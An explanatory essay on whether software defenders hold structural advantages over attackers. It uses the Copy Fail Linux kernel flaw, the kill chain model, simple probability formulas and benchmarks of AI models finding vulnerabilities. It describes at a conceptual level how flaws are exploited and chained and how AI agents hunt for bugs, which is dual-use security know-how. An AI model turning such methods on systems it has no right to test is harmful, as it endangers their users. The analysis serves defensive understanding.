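# Defender advantages in software security: knowing one's own code, reviewing each change, and breaking one link of an attack chain

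## The three advantages and the case against them

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to copy private data or take over the machine. Some practitioners argue that defenders have three advantages that come from their position rather than from greater skill, though the usual view in the field is that attackers have the easier job. Defenders know their own code, they can review each small change before it ships, and they need to stop only one of the several steps that an attack usually requires. This debate is older than capable AI, but it has revived now that AI can find vulnerabilities by itself.

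### The history of one flaw

The flaw known as Copy Fail is a good example because nearly every stage of it left a dated public record. It was in the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the whole machine. *CVE-2026-31431* (Schaumann, 2026) quotes the finders on how it got there. In 2017 a developer tried to speed up the code that lets ordinary programs ask the kernel to encrypt and decrypt data. The new version worked "in-place", writing its results into the same memory that held the input. It copied most of the input first, but it pointed to the original of the last piece, a tag that shows whether anyone has tampered with the data. As LWN's *A security bug in AEAD sockets* (2026) explains, a program can arrange for that original to be the kernel's own cached copy of a file. The kernel then writes four bytes into a file that the program has no right to alter. If the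 file runs with administrator rights, those four bytes are enough to start taking over the machine.

A change like this one reaches a project as a diff, a list of the lines added to and removed from the program. Many projects present the diff in a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the codebase. Change review means examining one proposed change before it is merged, with as much of the surrounding code as the reviewer needs. Whatever review the 2017 change received did not stop the flaw, which stayed in the kernel for more than eight years.

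The security firm Xint found the flaw with an AI auditing tool. Xint Code's *Copy Fail* reports that the scan took about an hour and covered the kernel's cryptography code. A whole-codebase scan extends that kind of search to everything in a project, no matter when the flaws were introduced.

To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, an input or program that makes the flaw do what the attacker wants. Xint's exploit is a 732-byte script. The finders ran it unmodified on four distributions (packaged versions of Linux, such as Ubuntu), and each time an ordinary user became root, the account that may do anything. But the script must start from an ordinary account, so an outsider can't use Copy Fail alone. It is one link in an attack chain, the sequence of steps that must all succeed for an attack to reach its goal. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026)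 warned that Copy Fail matters more when an attacker combines it with a flaw that lets outsiders run code on the machine. That combination is an exploit chain, an attack chain made of several exploits, each of which defeats one layer of protection. Some layers are barriers, which block a whole kind of step. One example is a sandbox, which confines a program to a few permitted actions. Another is the rule Xint recommends for machines running untrusted code, which forbids programs from connecting to the kernel's encryption service, whether or not the kernel has been repaired.

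According to the timeline in *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), a post on a personal blog, the kernel's security team received the report on 23 March 2026, and the fix entered the main version of the kernel nine days later, on 1 April. Walter (2026) quotes the fix, dated 26 March, in *6.18.22*. It mostly undoes the 2017 change, and the developer writes in the accompanying note that working in place had brought no benefit.

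Getting the repair onto people's machines took much longer. Outsiders could read it from 1 April, and on 29 April the finders published the flaw and the exploit. That day a post on the security mailing list of Openwall (2026) pointed out that affected kernels older than version 6.18 still had no fix, and both Red Hat and SUSE were shipping such kernels in current products. Ubuntu's makers released a stopgap that disabled the affected module. The repaired kernel followed, but as Stanescu (2026) notes in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)*, it has no effect until users restart their machines. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431 kernel* (2026), a public bug record, shows a customer asking on 4 May when updates would come, since two other distributions already had theirs. The first update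 came that evening, and more followed until 19 May. The patch gap, which is the time between outsiders being able to see a fix and users running it, lasted at least 33 days for Red Hat's paying customers.

So Copy Fail was an n-day by the time it was published, meaning a vulnerability with a published fix that some users have not installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix was available when attackers learned of it. PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, was a bad case in October 2026. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first observed attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix. Mass attacks began shortly after the fix came out, so attackers used the same two flaws first as zero-days and then as n-days.

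### Right once, right every time

David Bianco, a security researcher, quotes the case for the attacker in the talk *Five Lies & a Truth*: "Attackers only have to be right once; defenders have to be right every time." Security people call this the defender's dilemma. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) makes the same argument, that the attacker needs a single exploitable vulnerability while the defender must secure every asset and entry point. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* says the attacker needs one path that works.

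Suppose a program has 200 flaws and its maker finds and repairs 190 of them. An attacker can still choose from the remaining ten. The saying also holds over time. Linux's reviewers missed a flaw in 2017, and every mainstream distribution carried it into 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, answers that flaws are finite, so a maker could find them all.

As of late 2026, AI does much of the attacker's searching. The National Academies' experts say that AI reduces the steps and time needed for tasks including reconnaissance, finding vulnerabilities and deceiving staff. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) cites AI companies' own analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyber operations. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested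 eight models on real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities, with no description of the flaw. The models' recall, the share of the flaws they found, ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. It also varied with the harness, the program that gives a model its tools, directs its search and runs its tests. The experiment tested the models as defenders, but an attacker can also use a model to read the public changes of any open-source project. The National Academies' experts expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term, because checking alerts and rolling out patches involves many people and is harder to speed up.

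### The defenders' reply

The argument from local knowledge is that the people who write a program know things an outsider has to work out, such as what each part is for, which inputs come from strangers and which features nobody needs. For example, the Copy Fail exploit depends on an encryption routine named authencesn, and a kernel developer wrote on the oss-sec (2026) mailing list that there was "zero reason" for programs to have access to it. The same developer had sent in a patch to remove the shortcut that avoids copying data, a change that would have prevented the flaw. An outsider could learn from the code that the routine was reachable, but it took an insider to say that it never had to be, and the developer's comment came after the disclosure, too late to help.

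The argument for reviewing each change is that the defender has less code to read than the attacker. A flaw enters the program through some change, and the reviewer of that change has to consider only the diff and the code around it, while an attacker who arrives years later has to search the whole program. Yang and colleagues took their cases from projects such as Firefox, with millions of lines of code, and capped each change at 2,000 lines. They caution that a diff shows a reviewer "where to start looking but not what is wrong".

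The claim about chains has the longest history. In May 2009 Richard Bejtlich's blog post, TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), turned the old saying around. An intruder leaves many traces, and the defender has to notice only one of them to start a response. Two years later came the paper that gave the idea its usual name. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine, where it covers the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. All three worked at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and they divided an intrusion into seven stages:

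1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses a target and studies it.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs an exploit and a remote-control program into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, typically by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs.
5. Installation: the intruder plants a backdoor in order to stay.
6. Command and control: the infected machine calls out to the intruder's server and takes orders.
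7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came for, usually stealing data.

The intruder has to get through all seven stages of the attack, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". Hutchins and colleagues concluded, "contrary to conventional wisdom", that such intruders "have no inherent advantage over defenders".

Patching plays a small part in this scheme, filling only one cell in the paper's table of countermeasures, under exploitation. The argument depends much more on intruders repeating themselves. Persistent intruders try repeatedly and reuse tools and servers to keep their costs down, so an intruder with a zero-day can still fail because the defender recognises the delivery. The paper illustrates this with three attempts by one group. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover an unknown exploit. In March the intruders repackage the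 same exploit and deliver it by a new route. They get past the earlier defences, but another mitigation stops them. By June the defenders have protections at most stages.

Bianco objects that the old saying describes only the point of entry, and that after entry it is the intruder who has to get everything right. In 2023, Bianco proposed calling this the "attacker's dilemma", according to Security Magazine.

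The saying and the reply can both be true, because the saying is about the number of paths, any one of which is enough for the attacker, while the reply is about the links along a single path, all of which the attacker needs. If a company has two servers, and an attacker can capture each one only through a chain of three links, the attacker must succeed at all three links on one server, while the defender must break a link on both. More servers help the attacker and more links help the defender, by an amount that depends on the odds at each link. If the two chains share a link, the defender can break both with one barrier there.

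In an unusually confident essay of 31 March 2026, Louis Nyffenegger of PentesterLab (2026), a company that sells security training, argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, had just found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities with a simple procedure: go through a project's source files, ask the model for an exploitable bug in each, and verify the answers with a second pass. Many people thought this would help attackers. In his view, finding a zero-day used to take expertise, luck and patience, and AI agents now supply the luck and the patience. Defenders can use the best models on their own code, while the secretive teams that sell exploits often have to use weaker ones. Those teams also need a complete exploit chain. A typical one corrupts memory to get initial control, escapes the sandbox, raises its privileges to reach the kernel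 and then survives a reboot. Defenders never had time to audit every layer, but with an agent they can audit the sandbox one week and the boundary between processes the next.

Nyffenegger adds that a defender never has to prove a weakness exploitable before removing it: "If the code looks fragile, make it less fragile." Nyffenegger says little about reviewing changes before they ship, but writes that each new version may break a chain that attackers built against the previous one. Nyffenegger reports running this kind of loop on real code with Claude but gives no counts, so the essay is more a statement of the position than evidence for it.

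### Makers and operators

All of that advice is for people who can edit the code, and many defenders can't. A maker writes the software and can change it, while an operator only runs and configures it. A web shop may be the maker of its own ordering pages but an operator of the PHP and Linux underneath. Red Hat is somewhere in between. It can repair the kernels it ships, but its customers have to wait for those repairs.

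A maker can use all three advantages, but an operator can use some more fully than others. Operators rarely know the code, but they do know which machines run the program, who has accounts there, and which features anyone uses. That knowledge was useful against Copy Fail. According to Xint, switching off the affected module does no measurable harm to the vast majority of systems, but Stanescu warns that some applications may have no substitute for it, and only the operator can find out whether theirs is one of them. Operators mostly can't use narrow review, because they never see a diff for proprietary software. They can read every diff for open-source software, but if they dislike a change, they can only decline the update and lose the security repairs that come with it.

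Operators can do the most by breaking a link in the attack chain. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told them to take four steps that don't involve changing the kernel's source code: restrict access to affected systems, reduce administrator privileges, isolate internet-facing machines, and watch the logs for users who suddenly gain privileges.

PHP2Shell left operators with far fewer options. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the advice circulating before the fix included refusing certain kinds of upload or taking the site offline. When somebody suggested that turning off one setting might be enough, Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, replied that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP". The patch had to come from PHP's developers, who released it on 21 October for versions 8.2 to 8.5. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install it.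 But many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and operators with versions older than 8.2 had to move to a newer one first or hope that a distributor would adapt the patch.

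## Estimating who finds the flaws first

Searching for flaws costs money, and fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Before paying for a search, a software maker therefore needs a rough estimate of how many flaws there are and how often it and attackers will find the same ones. Early estimates were discouraging for defenders.

### Paddy and Brian

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagined a large product like Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants the list of informers on the British Army's computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian works for the army and has to find Paddy's bugs before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of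 the commercial evaluation labs, so he can do 10 million hours of testing a year.

With a million bugs to find, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours. Paddy finds one bug in his first year and Brian finds 10,000. Brian's bugs are only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed Paddy's. After ten years Brian still has only about a 10% chance of having found it, and by then Paddy has nine more. Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy but will probably miss Paddy's bug, because "different testers find different bugs". The paper prints 100,000 bugs and 10% for Brian's first year, which is ten times what its own inputs give. The corrected figures used here make Brian's position worse.

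Anderson considered how the defender might overcome this disadvantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers, or some contacts to trade bugs with, but he still works far less than Brian. Brian's testers remove bugs one at a time, so a better hope is a single change that removes thousands together. If half of the security-critical bugs are stack overflows, in which an oversized input spills into neighbouring memory, a new compiler might remove them all. The maker could also keep the security-critical part of the system small enough for people to find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that vendors would accept this, because it makes application developers' work harder.

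### When both sides get better

Paddy and Brian each find only a tiny share of the bugs. A simple formula shows what happens as those shares grow. The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any real program.

Suppose a program has N flaws. The defender goes first, and finds and fixes each flaw with probability d. Then the attacker finds each flaw with probability a. If the two search independently, the expected number of unfixed flaws in the attacker's hands is

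N × a × (1 − d)

Anderson's story fits this formula. Multiplying a million bugs by Paddy's one-in-a-million chance of finding each, and then by the 99% that Brian has missed, gives 0.99, or roughly the one bug Paddy finds. The next example is a program with 100 flaws where both sides have equally good tools, so a and d are the same.

| Share of the flaws each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
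|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.99 | about 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 10% |

Equal progress helps the attacker at first. When both sides go from finding 10% of the flaws to finding 50%, the number that the attacker finds and the defender misses nearly triples from nine, because the defender is still missing many flaws. Past 50%, each improvement in the defender's search removes more flaws from that number than the same improvement in the attacker's search adds. The number doesn't return to nine until both sides find 90%.

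The last column matters more when an attacker needs only one flaw. A defender who has fixed 99 flaws out of 100 has done very well, but is still more likely than not to have left something for an equally good attacker. In a larger program with 1,000 flaws instead of 100, the chance at 99.9% goes back up to 63%.

Finding those last few percent of flaws takes a lot of testing. If every flaw is equally hard to find, as in Anderson's model, going from 90% to 99% takes as much testing as reaching 90% did, and going to 99.9% takes the same amount again. Brian would need 230 years to find the first 90%. Real flaws vary in difficulty and testers find the easy ones first, so each step probably takes more testing than the one before.

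Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, arrived at the same formula in different notation and call the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They compare it to building a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around half a wall, so a whole wall is much more than twice as valuable. When both sides search only a little, the attacker benefits from gaps in the defender's coverage, but few gaps remain once the defender has covered nearly everything.

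In some contests, more investment by both sides never comes to favour the defender. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile example, every interceptor has some chance of missing, so doubling both missiles and interceptors lets twice as many missiles through. Software flaws are a better case for the defender because their number is limited and repairs are permanent. Eric Rescorla had argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to find the flaws that defenders find, so more searching on both sides would strongly favour attackers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching favours attackers while both sides search little, but favours defenders once both search a lot.

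In the model, the defender is everyone with an interest in fixing the program, combined, and the attacker is a single party. A maker usually faces many attackers. If ten of them each find a random 10% of the flaws, together they find about 65%, and the maker should use 65% for a. The model also covers only the search for flaws. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and concluded that no single answer describes how AI will affect all of them.

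### How often two searchers find the same flaw

The formula assumes that the attacker and defender find flaws independently. If both tend to look in the same places, the defender does better. The attacker is then left with N × a × (1 − r) usable flaws, where r is the share of the attacker's finds that the defender has also found and fixed. Suppose again that there are 100 flaws and each side finds half. If they search independently, r is 50% and the attacker has 25 usable flaws. If r is 80%, the attacker has 10, and if both sides find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has none.

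People first tried to measure r because governments had to decide whether to report the flaws they discovered or keep them for spying. Keeping a flaw secret is riskier if someone else is likely to find it. The standard example is the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It went unnoticed for years until a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm found it independently within days of each other.

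*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research organisation RAND, used records of 207 exploits from a private group that served as a stand-in for a nation-state's hackers between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, other people found and made public 5.7% of the group's secret flaws, and in a typical 90-day period they did so for 0.87%. Over the whole 14 years, 40% became public. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

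Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study used a small and possibly unusual collection of flaws, and that it counted flaws that became public, not those a rival government had also found and kept secret. The second limit is serious for a spy agency but matters less to a defender, since a rival's secret discovery doesn't fix anything. The RAND figure of about one in eighteen is close to what a software maker wants to know, which is the share of an attacker's stock of flaws that is lost in a year because of everyone else's searching.

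*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how many of more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers, nearly all of them serious, had a second, independent discoverer. The share was 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 2 flaws out of 57 for OpenSSL. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1% to 9%. The paper's figures come from a revised version, which lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three points, partly because Google's automatic testing system had been filing duplicates of its own reports.

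Even the revised rates are probably too low, because the count stops once the fix comes out and people no longer have a reason to report the flaw. In Chrome and Android, over 60% of second discoveries came within a month of the first report. Herr and colleagues studied people who wanted credit or a reward, while the group in RAND's data wanted flaws that nobody else would notice, so it isn't surprising that RAND found less overlap.

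### What AI has done to the overlap

Both studies describe a period when human experts did most of the difficult searching. In 2026 this began to change for the Linux kernel's developers. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who said in April that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and was now getting five to ten a day. Most were correct, and there were duplicates every day from people using slightly different tools, "something that never happened before". In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. According to the kernel's new documentation, bugs found with AI tend to turn up for several researchers at once, often on the same day. Secrecy protects users very little when that happens, and, as Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*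 explains, the project now requires people to report such bugs publicly.

These reports don't give a rate, though. If enough people search the same code, duplicates will be common even when any two of those people rarely find the same flaw. A controlled comparison published in November found little overlap. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports on a test by Echo, a security vendor, which gave three models the same three widely used open-source projects, harness and checking process. The models were Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 distinct potential issues remained. All three models found one of these issues, exactly two models found another 20, and only one model found each of the remaining 100.

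We can estimate N from this. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch carry marks. If two catches of 50 have 10 fish in common, the lake holds about 50 × 50 ÷ 10, or 250 fish. Echo's models found about 48 issues each on average, and any two of them shared about eight. The same calculation gives a total of roughly 300 issues, of which each model found about 16% and the three together found 121. One issue appeared in all three lists, which is about the number expected if models with that success rate searched completely independently.

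This is a rough estimate. It combines results from three projects and three models of unequal strength, and some of the issues are minor. The real total is higher than 300 if some flaws are hard for every model to find, and lower if each model specialises in different flaws. But a defender who runs two independent searches of their own code can do the same calculation using only the results. If the two searches find few of the same flaws, most of the flaws are probably still undiscovered.

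In the Echo results, if a defender fixes everything that one model finds and an attacker uses another, about 40 of the attacker's 48 issues remain open. Running two models only lowers that to about 33. To do much better, the defender has to run the same model as the attacker, and the kernel's duplicates suggest that people who use the same tools often find the same things. The searches were inexpensive, at about $303 for Mythos, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3, and the cheapest model found real issues that the most expensive one missed. But an attacker can also search for $22, which is much less than Paddy's thousand hours would cost.

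AI misses some flaws that older tools find. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares BigSleep, an AI bug finder, with a fuzzer, a program that generates enormous numbers of strange inputs and checks for crashes. Google runs both on new code in V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with a 25% overlap. Groß thinks this method understates the overlap, presumably because developers fix what one tool reports before the other can find it. In dedicated experiments on flaws reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%. A software maker that dropped the fuzzer because the AI found more would miss many vulnerabilities, and Groß recommends running both.

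Defenders may be on either side of the 50% peak. The models that Yang and colleagues tested on code changes found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, but a model reviewing a change has only a short piece of code to examine. A single cheap pass over a whole project seems to find much less, if the 16% from Echo's data is anywhere near right, and at that level better tools still help the attacker more. A maker gets past the peak by searching repeatedly, with several models and with fuzzers, and by fixing the flaws found.

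### Head starts and new code

The formula assumes that the defender searches first, which favors the defender. Suppose instead that both sides search at the same time and at the same steady speed until each has found all 100 flaws. The attacker ends up with no flaws left to use, but will have found about 50 of them first, and can use each of those until the defender finds it too and users install the fix. To find 90% of the flaws first, a defender has to search nine times as fast as the attacker, and to find 99% first, 99 times as fast.

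A late start makes this worse. If the attacker has already found 20 flaws when the defender begins, and they search at equal speed from then on, the attacker will find about 60 flaws before the defender does. A software maker with 20 years of old code is in this position if it starts scanning that code only after capable models are on general sale.

Makers can also start early by searching code before they publish it, when outsiders can't see it. Some have also had early access to better tools. Mozilla searched Firefox with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before most other people could use the model. A lead in tools lasts only until attackers have something comparable, and anyone can download GLM-5.3, which had validated finds that Mythos 5.1 missed.

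Defenders never finish finding flaws, because new code keeps adding them. If a project gains 20 new flaws a year, and its maker finds and fixes half of all the flaws present once a year, the number left after each search settles at 20. With a search that catches 90%, it settles at about two, and at 99% it is usually zero. If the team starts shipping ten times as much code of the same quality, all of these numbers go up tenfold, so the 90% search leaves about 22 flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automation to favour defence decisively if defenders can find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones arrive.

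Operators can use the formula too, but for them d is the share of flaws that the maker has fixed and whose fixes the operator has installed. If a maker has fixed 99% of the flaws and an operator has installed 90% of those fixes, the operator's d is 89%. An attacker who can find nearly every flaw could then use about 11 out of 100, compared with one on a fully updated system. The operator gains far more from installing the missing fixes than from anything the maker could still discover.

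### Whether the flaws can run out

These estimates depend on N, the number of flaws in the program, and nobody knows N for any large program. The security writers Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier ask whether flaws are sparse or dense. If a program has five flaws and the maker fixes four, the chance of success for an attacker who finds each flaw half the time falls from 97% to 50%. If it has 5,000 flaws, fixing four barely changes that chance, and fixing 4,000 still leaves 1,000 for the attacker to find. Makers like to announce how many flaws they have fixed, but that number doesn't show how safe the program is, because it could be nearly all of the flaws or hardly any.

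The old data couldn't settle how plentiful flaws are. Ablon noted that a long average life and few independent rediscoveries could mean that flaws are dense, in which case reporting one does little good, or that they are merely hard to find. In a 2019 USENIX column, Geer estimated about 100,000 new exploits a year across all software by multiplying a series of guesses. One guess was that half of all exploits never come to light, a figure chosen because there was no evidence either way. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier still lists how plentiful flaws are and how easy they are to find as unknowns.

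Recent evidence suggests that flaws are dense rather than sparse, at least in big old programs. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes work by Yan Shoshitaishvili and a group of undergraduates at Arizona State University, who used earlier GPT models to find around 300 flaws in the Linux kernel. The count rose to around 600 when they gave the models a better workflow, and to about 1,000 when they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities. A defender who stopped after fixing the first 300 would have left most of these flaws in place. The team also found flaws faster than it could write them up and propose fixes. Anderson joked about a similar problem in 2001, saying that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that it would stop reading them. Flaws still waiting to be fixed don't count towards d.

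Schneier expects AI to clear out the obvious flaws first. The subtle ones that remain will be worth more to attackers, who can spread the effort of finding one over many victims. Defenders can spread their effort too, but unlike attackers, they have to agree to share what they find.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) is much more hopeful. It argues that the number of defects is finite and that with the new models defenders "can finally find them all". Mozilla had previously thought it unrealistic to eliminate exploits, so it tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford one. Fuzzers found some bugs cheaply, but others took an expert reasoning through the source code. An attacker could pay an expert to spend months looking for one such bug, while Mozilla had to protect the whole browser. Once a model can do the expert's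 work, those bugs become cheap for both sides to find, and attackers gain much less by concentrating on one spot. In terms of the formula, Mozilla expects AI to move everyone past the peak.

Shortly after fixing 271 vulnerabilities that the model found, Mozilla reported that it had seen no kind of flaw that humans can find and the model can't. It also reported seeing no flaw that a top human researcher couldn't have found, which suggests that better models won't keep uncovering stranger kinds of bugs.

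The flaws are finite, as they were in Windows 2000, but it is doubtful that anyone can "find them all". A model can find examples of every kind of flaw and still miss half of the flaws of each kind, and Mozilla doesn't say what share of Firefox's flaws the model found. Seven months later, a newer version of Mythos missed issues that a much cheaper model caught, though Echo spent only $303 on that search and a browser maker would spend far more. If attackers have equally good tools, Mozilla needs to find and fix something like 99.9% of the flaws before it can expect to have none left for them to find.

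Mozilla's optimism also rests on the fact that people built Firefox in modules, so that humans can reason about whether each part is correct. This keeps the bugs possible to find. In a footnote, Mozilla warns that this could change as AI does more of the programming. Codebases might outgrow human comprehension, and their bugs might get more complicated as fast as the tools for finding them improve, or faster. N would then rise and d would fall. A maker can reduce this risk by refusing code that its own developers can't follow, even when it works. Otherwise it will end up studying its own program from the outside, much as an attacker does.

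## Putting knowledge of one's own code to use

A software maker does well when it finds a larger share of the flaws than attackers do, and knowing the code is supposed to make that possible. Daniel Miessler, a security writer, claims that whoever can see the most about a target and keep it all in mind will find its flaws fastest. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* objects that this is true only if all else is equal.

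Knowing the code means knowing its source, what the program is supposed to do, which inputs come from untrusted sources, what flaws it has had before, how to build and test it, and what settings it runs with. The owner can also change the code. Outsiders used to reconstruct this knowledge slowly and by hand. AI has made some of it easy to reconstruct but has barely helped with the rest.

### Source code and test systems

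Software makers who keep their source code secret ship a compiled program, which contains machine instructions instead of the text that people wrote. An outsider needs a tool called a disassembler to turn those instructions back into something readable. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what this now takes. They gave seven AI models the compiled files of twelve Windows kernel components, a disassembler, a debugger and virtual machines to crash, but no source code and no hint of where to look. Each model spent about a day on each component.

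The models reported 248 flaws, counting a flaw once for every model that found it, at an average of $105 each in AI fees. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, was the cheapest at $11 per flaw, and GLM 5.3 was the most expensive at $386. GPT-6 Sol found the most flaws, 116 at $37 each. Across all the experiments, 146 distinct flaws still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. Of those, 125 only leak information or stop the machine, which is much less serious than letting an attacker take it over.

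A software maker can hinder this work by withholding symbols, the names that programmers gave to functions. GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws without them, and 67% fewer without the disassembler. But even with symbols, the models found only 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed in those components during the nine months, so outsiders with a day's work per component still missed most of the flaws Microsoft learned about.

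Two other experiments gave the same agents the same targets with and without source code. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 13 Android apps. The agents succeeded in 28.8% of the test configurations when they had only an obfuscated copy of the app, in which the names are scrambled, and in 32.8% when they also had the source code. The number of distinct flaws rose proportionally more, from 12 to 17.

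*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 132 flaws in which an application fails to enforce its own rules about who may do what. The agents found 11.1% of the flaws with access only to the running application and 18.1% when they could also read the source. Source code probably mattered more here because the agents had no copy of the program to take apart. A company that runs its software on its own servers therefore benefits more from keeping the source secret than one that ships it to customers.

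Better models can make up for missing source code. XBOW (2026), which sells automated security testing, reported in April that GPT-5.5 without source code did better on its benchmark than GPT-5 with source code. The company ran the test itself, but the result suggests that keeping source code secret might protect a software maker for less than a year.

Test systems have also become quick to build. In *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes asking the model to find one dangerous class of bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library. The model built a fuzzing setup, on the grounds that people had already reviewed the source too thoroughly for more reading to help. The setup included variant builds of the library and starting inputs, and it produced several findings.

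An outsider can reproduce a test system only if they can run the software themselves. GPT-6 Sol ran more than 13,000 experiments on its private copies of Windows and crashed them 431 times. An attacker who tried that on someone else's server would probably be noticed.

### Past flaws and other hints

Anyone can look up a program's published flaws, and AI models' training data covers many of them. Yang, Xu and colleagues tested how much this helps by removing product names, version numbers and other identifying details from their applications. On a selection of 20 flaws, the agents succeeded in 21% of attempts without these details and 41% with them. In about a quarter of the attempts with names, the agent brought up past vulnerabilities or guessed at flaws typical of that product. This sometimes misled it. One agent looked for old flaws in Gitea, a code-hosting program, and missed the one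 that was there.

Attackers usually know the name of their target, so the higher figure is more realistic for well-known software. The lower figure better fits an application that a company wrote for its own use, because no model has been trained on text about it and its bug history is private. The company's own AI reviewer also lacks this information at first, so the company has to give it the bug history. The researchers chose the 20 flaws to include a balance of successes and failures, so the effect may be smaller or larger elsewhere.

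Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, varied the hints more systematically, using 1,507 old flaws from 188 software projects. The agent had to write an input that triggered a particular flaw, with one of four levels of information:

- Level 0: the code alone.
- Level 1: the code and a short description of the flaw.
- Level 2: a record of where the program crashes as well.
- Level 3: the fix as well.

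GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and about 9.4% at level 1, and did much better still when given the crash record and the fix. These percentages are out of date, and according to Kim and colleagues, Anthropic has stopped reporting this benchmark for new models because it is saturated. A searcher who knows roughly what to look for probably still does much better than one who doesn't.

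But these hints describe a flaw that somebody has already found, so they are more like what an attacker learns from a published fix. A maker looking for unknown flaws has vaguer hints, such as which module everyone is afraid to change or which feature a contractor finished in a hurry. CyberGym doesn't measure how much such hints help.

### What an outsider still has to guess

A program's trust boundaries are the places where untrusted input enters it. An outsider can find many of them by reading the code or testing the program. Home Assistant, one of the apps in Zhang and colleagues' test, reports a phone's location to a server, which can unlock the front door when the phone is back home. An agent discovered that the app accepted location reports from any other app on the phone, so a malicious app could unlock the door. Each attempt was limited to two hours, so mapping a boundary like this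 one no longer takes an expert a week.

Settings are harder to learn from outside. Kim and colleagues counted only flaws that work on a default installation, which is the sensible place for an attacker to practise because anyone can get one. If an operator turns off unused features and restricts who can connect, the system differs from the attacker's practice copy. The attacker then has to probe the real system to find the differences. AI can speed up the probing, but it still has to interact with that system.

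A program's intended behavior is the hardest part to reconstruct, because source code shows only what the program does. Yang, Xu and colleagues give an example from Graylog, a program for managing logs. Ordinary users were supposed to create access tokens, which other programs use like passwords, only for their own accounts. Graylog checked that the user had permission to create a token, then created one for whichever account the request named. An ordinary user could therefore name an administrator and receive a token with the administrator's powers. Nothing crashed, and the reply looked the same as for a legitimate request.

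Agents often miss flaws like this. The most common cause of failure, the main problem in 35% of failed attempts, was that the agent never worked out who should not be able to do what. More searching helped only a little. With an hour and $50 per attempt, agents succeeded in 8 of 160 attempts on ten previously unsolved flaws. Stronger models might do better, since the AI provider's safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model tested.

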